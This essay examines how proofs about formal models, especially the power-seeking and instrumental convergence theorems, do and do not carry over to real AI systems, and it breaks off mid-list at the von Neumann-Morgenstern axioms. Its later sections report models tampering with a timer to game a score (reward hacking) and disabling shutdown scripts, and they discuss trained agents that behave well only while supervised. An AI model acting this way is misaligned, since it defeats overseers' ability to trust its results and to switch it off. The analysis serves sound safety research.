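# How Formal Models in AI Safety Theory Relate to Real AI Systems

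## What connects a formal model to a real AI system?

AI safety theory uses mathematics and logic to study how AI systems might behave, including systems far more capable than any in use. Many of its best-known results are theorems about formal models. A formal model is a set of mathematical objects and rules that people can prove things about. For example, it may represent an agent as a function that takes observations and returns actions, and a goal as a list of numbers. Theorists have proved such theorems about agents that gather power, the limits of controlling or verifying software, and what any capable agent must be like. The target system is the real system the modeller wants to learn about, such as a trained AI model in use. A correct proof shows that a theorem holds in the formal model, but whether it also holds for the target system is a separate question.

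The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and all its premises are actually true. For example, this argument is valid: every system that maximises reward resists shutdown; this chatbot maximises reward; so this chatbot resists shutdown. It would remain valid even if both premises were false, so we learn nothing about the chatbot from it unless we have a separate reason to accept the premises. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can certify that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true of the chatbot.

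### A proof about a thermostat

Suppose an engineer models a thermostat with one number, T, and a heater that is either on or off. The thermostat checks T once a minute. It switches the heater on if T is below 19 degrees, switches it off if T is above 21, and otherwise leaves it as it was. The engineer assumes that T starts between 19 and 21, that T never changes by more than half a degree in a minute, and that T does not fall while the heater is on or rise while it is off. T therefore always stays between 18.5 and 21.5.

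The proof goes minute by minute. If T is between 19 and 21 at one check, it can change by at most half a degree before the next, so it stays between 18.5 and 21.5. If T is between 18.5 and 19, the heater is on and T cannot fall, so it ends the minute between 18.5 and 19.5. If T is between 21 and 21.5, the heater is off and T cannot rise, so it ends the minute between 20.5 and 21.5. In each case, T is still in the range at the next check, so the same reasoning applies to the following minute.

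Now somebody puts the thermostat on a shelf beside a lamp, which warms the sensor so that it reads 4 degrees higher than the air in the room. The reading stays between 18.5 and 21.5, as the engineer proved, so the room stays between 14.5 and 17.5 and the people in it are cold. The proof has no errors, but the engineer took T to stand for the temperature of the room, and in this house it stands for the sensor's reading.

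A correspondence claim states which real thing each symbol in a model stands for, and how closely. "T is the temperature of the room, to within half a degree" is a correspondence claim, and here it is false. The engineer's three assumptions about T are preconditions, meaning that a theorem assumes them and applies to the target system only if they hold there. To check a precondition, one must first know what its symbols refer to. Checking either the correspondence claim or the preconditions requires a thermometer, and more mathematics can't replace the measurement.

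Philosophers of science have analysed correspondence claims in more detail. In *Modeling*, Weisberg (2016) holds that a model is a structure together with an interpretation, which has four parts. The assignment specifies which part of the target each part of the model stands for. The modeller has to supply it because the structure alone does not determine it. The same exponential curve can describe a growing population or a nuclear chain reaction. The scope specifies which features of the model to take seriously and which to ignore as by-products of its construction. The other two parts are standards of fidelity, one for how closely the model's outputs must match the real ones and one for how closely its inner workings must match the real causes. In Weisberg's terms, the engineer got the assignment wrong.

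Weisberg adds that modellers always compare a model with a target, which is a set of features they have picked out from a real thing, and that different people can pick different targets from the same thing. In AI, one theorist may use "the system" to mean only a network's weights, another may include the software that lets the network run commands, and a third may include the staff who can retrain it or switch it off. The choice matters because a theorem can be true of one of these targets and false of the others.

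### Agents, policies and utilities

Most models in AI safety theory are models of choice, and the most common is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a numerical reward for each state, and a table of probabilities for the next state, given the current state and the agent's action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

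A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected reward. Theorists usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay, so a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much as one now.

A cleaning robot with three states shows how the optimal policy can depend on the discount factor γ. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each minute on the floor and nothing at its dock or at the bottom of the stairs. Each minute it keeps cleaning, it has a 10 per cent chance of falling down the stairs, where it stays for good. Going back to the dock is safe, and the robot can return to the floor a minute later. From the floor, always cleaning is worth 1/(1 − 0.9γ), and alternating between cleaning and docking is worth 1/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.5 constant cleaning is better, by 1.82 to 1.33. At γ = 0.99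 alternating is better, by about 50 to 9. The two are equal at γ = 0.9. Changing γ alone can therefore determine whether the optimal policy risks a fall, so anyone who applies a theorem about optimal policies has to say what γ corresponds to in the real system.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. The agent prefers the outcome with the higher number, and the gamble with the higher average. Suppose an agent likes a walk better than a book and a book better than a nap, and is indifferent between the book and a coin toss for the walk or the nap. The utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 represent its preferences, as do 30, 20 and 10. These numbers summarise what the agent would choose, and they need not be stored anywhere inside it. The phrase "the system's utility function" may therefore refer to a pattern in the system's behaviour or to a mechanism inside it.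 These are different claims about how the model corresponds to the system, and they need different evidence.

Models of this sort usually put the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, calls these models "dualistic" and uses two characters to show what they omit. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it, and the world can alter her because she is made of the same stuff. An AI that runs on a server is in Emmy's position. Treating it as Alexei is an idealisation, a deliberate falsehood that keeps the model tractable.

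*Embedded Agency* belongs to agent foundations, the research that seeks mathematical theories of agency, reasoning and goals in order to make advanced AI safe. Its researchers deliberately try to prove theorems about systems that may not exist yet. Altair (2025) explains in *Agent foundations* that nobody can experiment on very powerful agents before someone builds them, and that building them to find out would be too dangerous. Altair also thought that the AI models of the time did not display the phenomenon in question. On this view, researchers do know the underlying laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the workings of learning algorithms, and can try to deduce what follows from them. Altair cites as precedent Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation, which did not, as far as Altair can tell, depend on experiments. Critics doubt that agency will prove as tidy a subject as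 computation, and the value of the whole field is disputed. But if Altair is right about the danger, a proof may be the only evidence that can arrive in time, which makes it very important to know what its terms refer to.

### Five places where the link can break

A theorem can be correct and still fail to reach the machine at any of these points:

- The meaning of a term: T was the sensor and not the room, and "reward" can mean a quantity that an agent tries to maximise or a number that a training program uses to adjust a network.
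- A precondition: if someone leaves a window open on a freezing night, the temperature falls while the heater is on, and the engineer's proof no longer covers the house.
- The quantifier, which is the "all", "most" or "some" in the theorem: a proof about most thermostats in a catalogue leaves open whether the one on the wall is among them, and "most" also depends on how one counts.
- A limit, such as infinite computation or infinite data: *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* grants that singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning, is rigorous, but argues that the finite size of real neural networks restricts its use.
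- The physical implementation: the program orders the heater off and a stuck relay keeps it on, and, as *Embedded Agency* points out, even an AI that knows its own source code perfectly cannot know its hardware perfectly.

A wrong meaning is probably the hardest of these to notice. If a window is open, the number on the thermostat's display falls. With the lamp, the display shows 20 degrees all winter, so an engineer who checks it will think the theorem holds.

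### How a false model can inform

A model with false assumptions can still be useful, as physics shows. Weisberg's earlier paper *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. Scientists do this all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the examples of frictionless planes, point masses, and agents who are omniscient and fully rational. It also distinguishes distortion from omission. Treating planets as perfect spheres introduces a falsehood into a model, whereas leaving out their colours does not.

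One of the encyclopedia's examples is a model of motion on an ice rink that treats the ice as frictionless. If a puck leaves the stick at 10 metres per second, the model predicts that it will keep that speed forever. If friction actually slows the puck by 0.1 metres per second every second, its true speed after one second is 9.9, and the model is wrong by about 1 per cent. After 50 seconds the true speed is 5, half what the model predicts, and after 100 seconds the puck has stopped. The model is therefore accurate enough for studying a shot on goal, but not for working out where a lost puck will end up.

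Ronald Laymon, whose account the encyclopedia summarises, turned this into a condition. If real cases behave more and more like the ideal case as they get closer to it, then conclusions about the ideal case carry over to real cases near it. The puck's speed after one second meets this condition, because it gets closer to 10 as the ice gets smoother. Whether the puck ever stops does not meet it. With any friction at all, the puck eventually stops, but on frictionless ice it never does. Smoother ice only delays the stop, so the ideal case gives the wrong answer for every real rink. Physicists call this a singular limit, and they also find it in the theory of phase transitions, such as freezing and boiling. A theorem about an agent with unlimited computing time might be approximately true of agents with a large but finite amount, or it might be false of all of them, and the theorist has to find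 out which.

What a user can conclude about the room also depends on what they know about the error the lamp causes. If they know that the sensor always reads exactly 4 degrees high, they can subtract 4 and get a true and precise theorem about the room. If they know only that the lamp adds heat, they can still conclude that the room never goes above 21.5 degrees, but they can't set a lower limit on its temperature. If people keep switching the lamp on and off, the reading can jump by several degrees in a minute, which violates the half-degree precondition, so the theorem no longer applies even to the reading.

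"Subtract 4" is a simple example of what the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen call a key, a rule that turns properties of a model into properties to expect in its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) gives the example of the London Tube map, whose key pairs colours with lines. Keys can be much harder to find. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through water cannot multiply its drag by 100 to get the ship's drag, because the relation is nonlinear, and working it out takes a thorough study. For many theorems about idealised agents, nobody has written down a key.

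How closely a model must match reality also depends on the question being asked. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling used dimes and nickels on a chessboard to represent households of two racial groups. Each household wanted at least 30 per cent of its neighbours to be of its own group, and otherwise moved to the nearest empty square. Weisberg reports that in a computer version with a 51 by 51 grid, households usually end up with about 70 per cent of their neighbours from their own group. No city is a regular grid, but for the question of how a mixed city could possibly become segregated, Weisberg requires only that the model's outcome resemble the real one. If the question is what would happen in a particular city, the rules by which households move must resemble how people there actually decide. A theorem that some possible agent would resist shutdown addresses the first kind of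 question, about what could happen. People who cite it as a forecast about a particular product are using it to answer the second kind, so they need to explain how that product makes its choices.

Philosophers dispute how much checking is enough. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1983 that a theory's power to explain has little to do with its truth, though on Weisberg's reading she did want a model to resemble its target in causal structure. Ernan McMullin replied in 1985 that scientists can justify a false assumption by removing it and seeing what changes. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, defend a modest version of McMullin's reply and use his example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr assumed that the nucleus stays at rest and that the orbiting electron doesn't radiate, and he ignored relativity. Physicists knew at the time that none of this was strictly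 right. But the model's value for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of hydrogen's light, was close to existing measurements. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model. His version accounted for fine detail in hydrogen's spectrum and reduced to Bohr's for electrons much slower than light, so Bohr's main results had not depended on leaving relativity out. Sommerfeld's version still contained other false assumptions, such as a proton with no internal structure.

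Angela Potochnik argues that scientists rarely try to remove their idealisations or control their influence, and Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that some idealisations cannot be removed without wrecking the model. Luo and Chua reply that these objections count against demanding a complete description of the world, which nobody could provide, but not against testing one assumption at a time within a stated range. That seems right for physics. But early trust in Bohr's model came largely from measurements that physicists could make on hydrogen. Theorists studying an AI system already in use can take measurements too. If nobody has built the agent they are studying, they can still weaken an assumption, as Sommerfeld did. For example, they could relax the assumption of perfect optimality or unlimited memory and rework the proof. If the conclusion no longer follows, there was never much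 reason to expect it to hold for a real machine.

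## Do the power-seeking theorems show that real AI systems will seek power?

The best-known proofs in AI safety theory concern power. They try to make precise the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of these means includes surviving, acquiring resources, thinking better and protecting one's present goals. The usual illustration is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If a strong enough form of the thesis is true, people could predict that a very capable AI system would resist shutdown even if they knew nothing about its goals.

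### What the original theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose final version appeared in 2021, developed a theory of what optimal policies tend to do in a Markov decision process. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they draw a reward function R at random from some distribution, find how much an optimal policy would earn from s, and average over the draws:

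POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R earns from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total future reward into an average per step, so the result stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a cleaning robot will end up permanently in one of three states: off, in the kitchen or in the hall. At the start it can switch itself off or roll into a corridor that leads to both rooms. Let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. The off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The corridor has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Rolling into the corridor therefore counts as seeking power, even though it gives the robot no influence over anyone.

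These figures depend on the distribution. If only the off state ever carried a reward, it would have the most POWER. To get a result that doesn't depend on one choice of distribution, Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states, list all its permutations, and let the permutations "vote". Take the rewards 10, 5 and 0, and a robot that cares only about its average reward in the long run:

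| Off | Kitchen | Hall | Best final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Kitchen |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Hall |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Hall |

Being off is best in two of the six rows, and staying on is best in the other four. The proof of the general result works by swapping rewards. In any row where off is best, swapping the rewards for off and the kitchen produces a row where the kitchen is best. Different starting rows produce different new rows, so staying on must be best in at least as many rows as being off.

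The theorem about keeping options open extends this to whole regions of states. Suppose one action leads to a large region and another to a small one, and the agent has no other way into either. Suppose also that swapping the labels of some states turns every course available in the small region into one available in the large region. Then, for any initial rewards and any discount factor, entering the large region is optimal under at least as many permutations of those rewards as entering the small one. "Most" here means at least half of the permutations under which one choice is better than the other. A strict majority requires a further condition, roughly that the large region also offers something extra that could be worth choosing.

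For shutdown, the paper uses a corollary that agents maximising average reward tend not to end up in any one particular state where they could stay forever. If an agent can never leave the off state, it can avoid ending up there only by never entering it. But the corollary also applies to the kitchen, which, like the off state, is best in only two rows of six. The robot "tends to avoid" being off in the same sense that it tends to avoid settling in any particular room, except that it can pass through the kitchen on its way elsewhere.

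The theorem also does not follow trivially from the definition of POWER, because a route to a state with more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The route to the state with less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3, because the other route is a detour for most reward functions.

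The proof is valid, but it requires strong assumptions. It covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and the match between regions has to be exact, which is rare when outcomes are random. Suppose a left-hand door sends the robot to the kitchen with 60 per cent probability and to the hall with 40 per cent. A right-hand door leads to two levers. One sends the robot to the attic with 61 per cent probability and to the cellar with 39 per cent, and the other reverses these odds. The levers give the robot more control, but relabelling the rooms can't turn probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent into 61 and 39, so the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their similarity condition hard to satisfy.

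The result is also weaker in environments where the agent can go back. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A far-sighted agent therefore loses almost nothing by entering a state it can leave again. So the argument about shutdown depends on the model treating "off" as permanent. If the owners restart the robot every morning, the agent can leave the off state, and the corollary about states in which the agent stays forever no longer applies. Operators routinely stop and restart most software. Permanent deletion or retraining would match the model's off state better, and anyone who uses the theorem has to specify whether they mean a temporary stop, deletion or retraining.

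### Ten ways to be off

Now suppose the modeller splits the off state into ten final states, one for each pattern that could be left in the robot's memory. If the model's twelve final states all carry different rewards, the best one is an off state in 10 out of every 12 permutations. The POWER of being off, if the robot can choose among the ten patterns, rises from 1/2 to 10/11. "Most" reward functions now favour shutdown, though nothing in the house has changed. If the modeller instead keeps a single off state and merges the kitchen and the hall into a single state called "on", the permutations favour on and off equally often.

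Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns this into an objection by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that agents tend to enter it. Defenders who accept this must also accept that we could easily make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. They could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but they would then have to give up the method of counting states that they used to argue that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

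One can avoid the dilemma by counting only reward functions that give all ten off states the same value, which brings the answer back to two in six. But then one has to explain why the kitchen and hall should get separate rewards when memory patterns should not. That explanation would have to come from facts about which states the robot's training can distinguish, and the model does not include training.

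*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows how much this choice matters by analyzing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. If every possible screen can have its own reward, a large majority of reward functions favor leaving the first room, because leaving makes far more screens available than staying does. If the reward in the same game depends only on which items the player has collected, the paper's argument for a learning algorithm that can explore a few more rooms yields only the weakest version of "most", at least half. To apply a count to a real system, one would need to know which of its possible goals are distinct and how often training produces each.

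### When power costs something

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things would help an agent achieve many different goals, so many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a stronger one, that many agents would pursue these things to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Arguments for catastrophe need the stronger claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because other people and the rule of law matter too. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others, and they say explicitly that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

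In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine the inference. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about, and represents this ignorance as a probability distribution over all possible desires. The distribution favours no outcome, and knowing how much Sia likes one outcome gives no information about how much it likes another. In any one-off choice, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With n acts available, Sia chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so each of three acts has at least a 25 per cent chance.

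This is compatible with the vote of 4 to 2, because there the robot makes another choice after it enters the corridor. Suppose instead that a coin flip decides whether it goes to the kitchen or the hall. If the rewards are again 10, 5 and 0, staying on is worth the average of the two rooms' rewards. Shutting down is then better if its reward is 10, worse if it is 0, and equally good if it is 5. The bias against shutdown disappears, although the robot still has two possible futures if it stays on. The majority for staying on came from the robot's ability to choose later, and Gallow does find a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later.

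Gallow finds two more biases, one towards acts that leave less to chance and one towards keeping one's present desires. None of the three amounts to a general bias towards survival or resources. If Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than shutting it down, so the first of these two biases could favour shutdown. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes the bias towards keeping desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

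*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes the most careful positive case. It replaces the Markov decision process with a finite decision tree and allows any utility function over final outcomes. At each point in the tree, an agent has access to a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). If one branch offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to take the first. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent almost certainly takes the first branch, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

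This version also handles the two levers. Pulling the first lever with probability 21/22 and the second with probability 1/22 gives odds of exactly 60 to 40, so the right-hand door offers a relabelled copy of what the left-hand door offers. A random agent is therefore at least as likely to choose the right-hand door, but not necessarily more likely. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. The first is a relabelled copy of the lottery from going up, and the second is extra. But the extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it. Every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 still goes up, and every agent with the opposite preference goes down, so a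 random agent is equally likely to go up or down.

Tarsney argues that an agent that survives has every lottery available to a dead one. A dead agent has only one, the future in which it does nothing, and a living agent could apparently get the same lottery by staying idle. Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealisation. It works if the outcomes leave out how the agent came to survive. If they include it, an agent that has resisted its operators can no longer reach the future in which it obeyed them, just as someone who got rich by robbing a bank can no longer be rich and honest. Survival by resistance then offers a different set of lotteries rather than a larger one, and the theorem does not rank the two sets. Gallow argues that the outcomes should include such details because real agents can care about them.

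Whether these theorems apply to an agent therefore depends on how much it cares about the way it gets power. Tarsney concludes that power often does not predict an agent's choices, since many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. Predictions improve for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent with that much power could bring about almost any outcome it could have reached otherwise. Even then, the agent must not mind what it has to do to get that power.

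### Where the goals come from

Permuting an agent's rewards describes a different agent. Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can learn little about the original agent from such others unless it could easily have been one of them. Suppose someone who helps an old lady across the street values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that the helper could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it doesn't make the helper more likely to commit one. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), calls the underlying assumption "designer neutrality", because the theorems leave out the judgement that designers use. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually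 try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

The objection is right about the theorem, but it leaves open what training does produce, which counting permutations cannot settle. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, partly because language models show good moral understanding. When asked whether it would give every human tumours to cure cancer faster, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. This is stronger evidence about what the model can recognise as wrong than about how it would act during a long task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training might reinforce a bad goal. A system pursuing that goal could behave well for as long as it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high reward it earned would strengthen the goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential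 Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith expects capable planners with problematic objectives to have incentives towards power by default, but allows that training them not to seek power in unintended ways may not be very hard.

Two later theorems bring training into the mathematics. Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They treat the process that produces behaviour as a function that takes in a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. The process is retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if, whenever a parameter favours A, some reshuffling of that parameter favours B. If n different reshufflings do this and the sets of parameters they produce don't overlap, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. Even a simple process can be retargetable, such as a rule that makes the agent walk into a ghost only when a number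 from 1 to 6 is a 1. A rule that always makes the agent walk into the ghost isn't retargetable, because changing the number doesn't change the outcome.

The theorems are hard to apply to a real system because we have to know whether changing its parameters retargets it among immediate actions or among final outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five actions, one of which is to climb down. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down at once. A process that can be retargeted among immediate actions will, under most parameters, pick one of the other four and die, while a process that can be retargeted among final outcomes will tend to survive. The same theorem gives opposite predictions in the two cases, and choosing between them requires knowing how the system was trained.

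Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods are more retargetable over outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so rewards outside that room can't affect what it learns, whereas an algorithm that explores well can learn to go wherever the reward is. They concluded in 2022 that training agents was not yet dangerous, because the agents of the time could not learn long enough sequences of actions to resist their designers. Agents have since become much more capable, so that reason no longer holds. But Turner and Tadepalli themselves call the link from retargetable training to real-world power-seeking speculation, and their argument still relies on counting reward functions, including ones that no company would use.

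*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit the training data, meaning reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. It assumes that the agent learns one of these at random, then enters a situation it never met in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. If the agent can reach n states to which it can keep returning, and it gives enough weight to future rewards, at least n/(n + 1) of these reward functions lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent when there are nine such states.

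The proof again uses swaps. Suppose the robot would rather shut down than go to a new room and stay there. It collects the shutdown reward once and the room's reward many times, and rewards are never negative, so the shutdown reward must be larger. Swapping the two rewards makes the robot prefer the room. Training never visited either state, so the swapped rewards fit the training data just as well. There are nine rooms, and each gives a different swap.

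Each assumption does a lot of work here:

- Shutdown pays only once, whereas in the original theorem a robot that is off collects its reward forever.
- Rewards cannot be negative. If every minute of activity costs the robot a point and shutdown costs a single point, shutdown is best.
- The agent never experienced shutdown in training. If developers include shutdowns in the training data, the swap may no longer fit the data, and the proof fails.
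- No state from training is reachable from the new situation, so the training data place no limits on any reward that matters there.

Under the last assumption, the "compatible" goals are almost as unconstrained for this choice as those in the original theorem. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate their idea with CoinRun, a game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is good evidence that an agent can learn a goal its designers didn't intend, but poor evidence that training picks at random among compatible goals, because the agent generalised in a simple and rather predictable way. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

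Turner has become one of the sharper critics of the original result. In later online comments, Turner described fantasising about retracting the paper on optimal policies, while standing by the one on retargetability. Turner's objection is that a theorem about policies that maximise a reward function has little relevance to a trained network if training doesn't produce networks that maximise reward.

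### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would seek power. They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that its reward is the number on the box, and that its reward is whatever number the camera reads. An agent that plans well under uncertainty has a reason to test them, for example by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. When it receives a reward of 1, it learns that its reward depends on what the camera reads. From then on, its best plan is to keep control of the camera and prevent anyone from interfering, and more resources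 are always of some use for doing so.

Cohen and colleagues derive power-seeking from a single goal rather than from a count of reward functions. They state their assumptions, including that the agent plans rationally, that it loses little by testing the hypotheses, and that it has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended. They also model the agent throughout as choosing actions for the reward it expects to observe.

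Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) denies that trained networks must be like this. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, the program lets a network act, computes a reward, and then changes the network's weights by an amount proportional to

reward × gradient of log π(action | state)

where π is the probability that the network gave to the action it took. A high reward makes that action more likely in similar situations. The reward is a number in the update rule, and the network need not receive it as an input or represent it in any way. After training ends, the network goes on acting with no reward at all. And if it never held the paper in front of the camera during training, no update ever made that action more likely. Turner and Tadepalli summarise the point in a footnote to their own theorem: reward modifies how a network generalises,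 without ensuring that it will optimise reward in new situations. Thorstad's earlier paper draws the same line between the function that designers reward and whatever the system learns to optimise internally.

Supporters of the other view can reply that some systems do contain a search for reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, predicts rewards and future values and searches for moves that score well on them, so "it maximises predicted reward" describes a computation that engineers can identify. But the predictions are learned from past data, so whether such a system would value tampering depends on which of the two hypotheses about the camera its model has learned. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, but the models'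 training text also discusses rewards and graders, and the models can reason in words about how somebody will score their work. A network that began with no representation of its reward could therefore acquire one.

The disagreement is thus narrower than the titles suggest. Turner shows that training a model on reward does not necessarily make it seek reward. Cohen and colleagues show what a capable planner would do if it did seek reward and could imagine taking control of the channel that delivers it. We have to observe a given model to find out which description fits it.

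### What experiments on current models support

The clearest evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. In *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR described how OpenAI's o3, when asked to speed up a program, tampered with the timer instead. METR found such behaviour in about 30 per cent of o3's runs on a set of research-engineering tasks, but in below 1 per cent on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this sort of behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no each time.

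That last result is relevant to the chatbot that refused to spread tumours, because a model can give the right answer about what people want and still do something else during a task. The experiment doesn't show whether o3 was pursuing the score itself or had picked up habits that scored well in training, since either would lead it to tamper with the timer. It is more informative to see what agents look for when nobody has shown them the scoring function. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that the agents in a July 2026 security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. This fits better with the view that some trained systems come to care about their score, at least while they are being evaluated, than with the view that reward only produces habits.

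The most direct tests of whether models resist shutdown are in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research. They gave models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer, and partway through, a notice warned that the machine was about to shut down. Several models, including o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish. Some did so even when told not to interfere, in one condition up to 97 per cent of the time. The rates varied widely with the wording and position of the instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they explicitly told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models they tested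 no longer resisted.

These experiments support a modest form of instrumental convergence. A model with a task to finish will sometimes remove an obstacle to finishing it, such as a shutdown, as Russell's coffee robot would. The power-seeking theorems don't predict how often this happens, because the models' goals came from training and instructions, not from a shuffled list of rewards. They also don't explain why a change of wording matters so much. An agent that valued survival for almost any purpose should not give it up because of one clearer sentence, unless obeying that sentence was among its purposes. Disabling a script to finish some problems is also very far from the catastrophic pursuit of power for which Thorstad wants evidence.

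All of this evidence is about behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage that an agent might face whatever its goals. It reports that power-seeking has been proved for optimal policies under symmetric rewards and measured in small simulated worlds. According to the paper, it is still an open empirical question whether trained frontier models internally represent shutdown as a disadvantage.

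## Can a theorem say what every capable agent must be like?

The power-seeking theorems concern what agents with different goals would do. Other theorems have the form "any system that performs well enough, whatever its goals, has structure X". Researchers in agent foundations call them selection theorems, because training, evolution and market competition all select for performance. If one of them applied to future AI systems, people would know something about those systems before anyone built them. The best-known candidates for X are a utility function and a model of the world.

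### Money pumps

Suppose an AI travel assistant prefers Rome to Oslo, Oslo to Lisbon, and Lisbon to Rome, and will pay €5 to swap a ticket for one it prefers. It holds a ticket to Rome. A trader offers it Lisbon for the Rome ticket and €5, then Oslo for the Lisbon ticket and €5, then Rome for the Oslo ticket and €5. After accepting all three offers, the assistant has the ticket it started with and is €15 poorer, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump.

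An assistant that knows all the offers in advance can escape this pump. It can foresee that if it holds the Oslo ticket, it will swap it for Rome and end up €15 down. It would rather keep Lisbon and be €5 down, so it turns down Oslo. Philosophers have therefore designed more elaborate pumps for agents with foresight.

Money pumps matter in AI safety because of their supposed link to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, and it has four axioms:

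- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one of them as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
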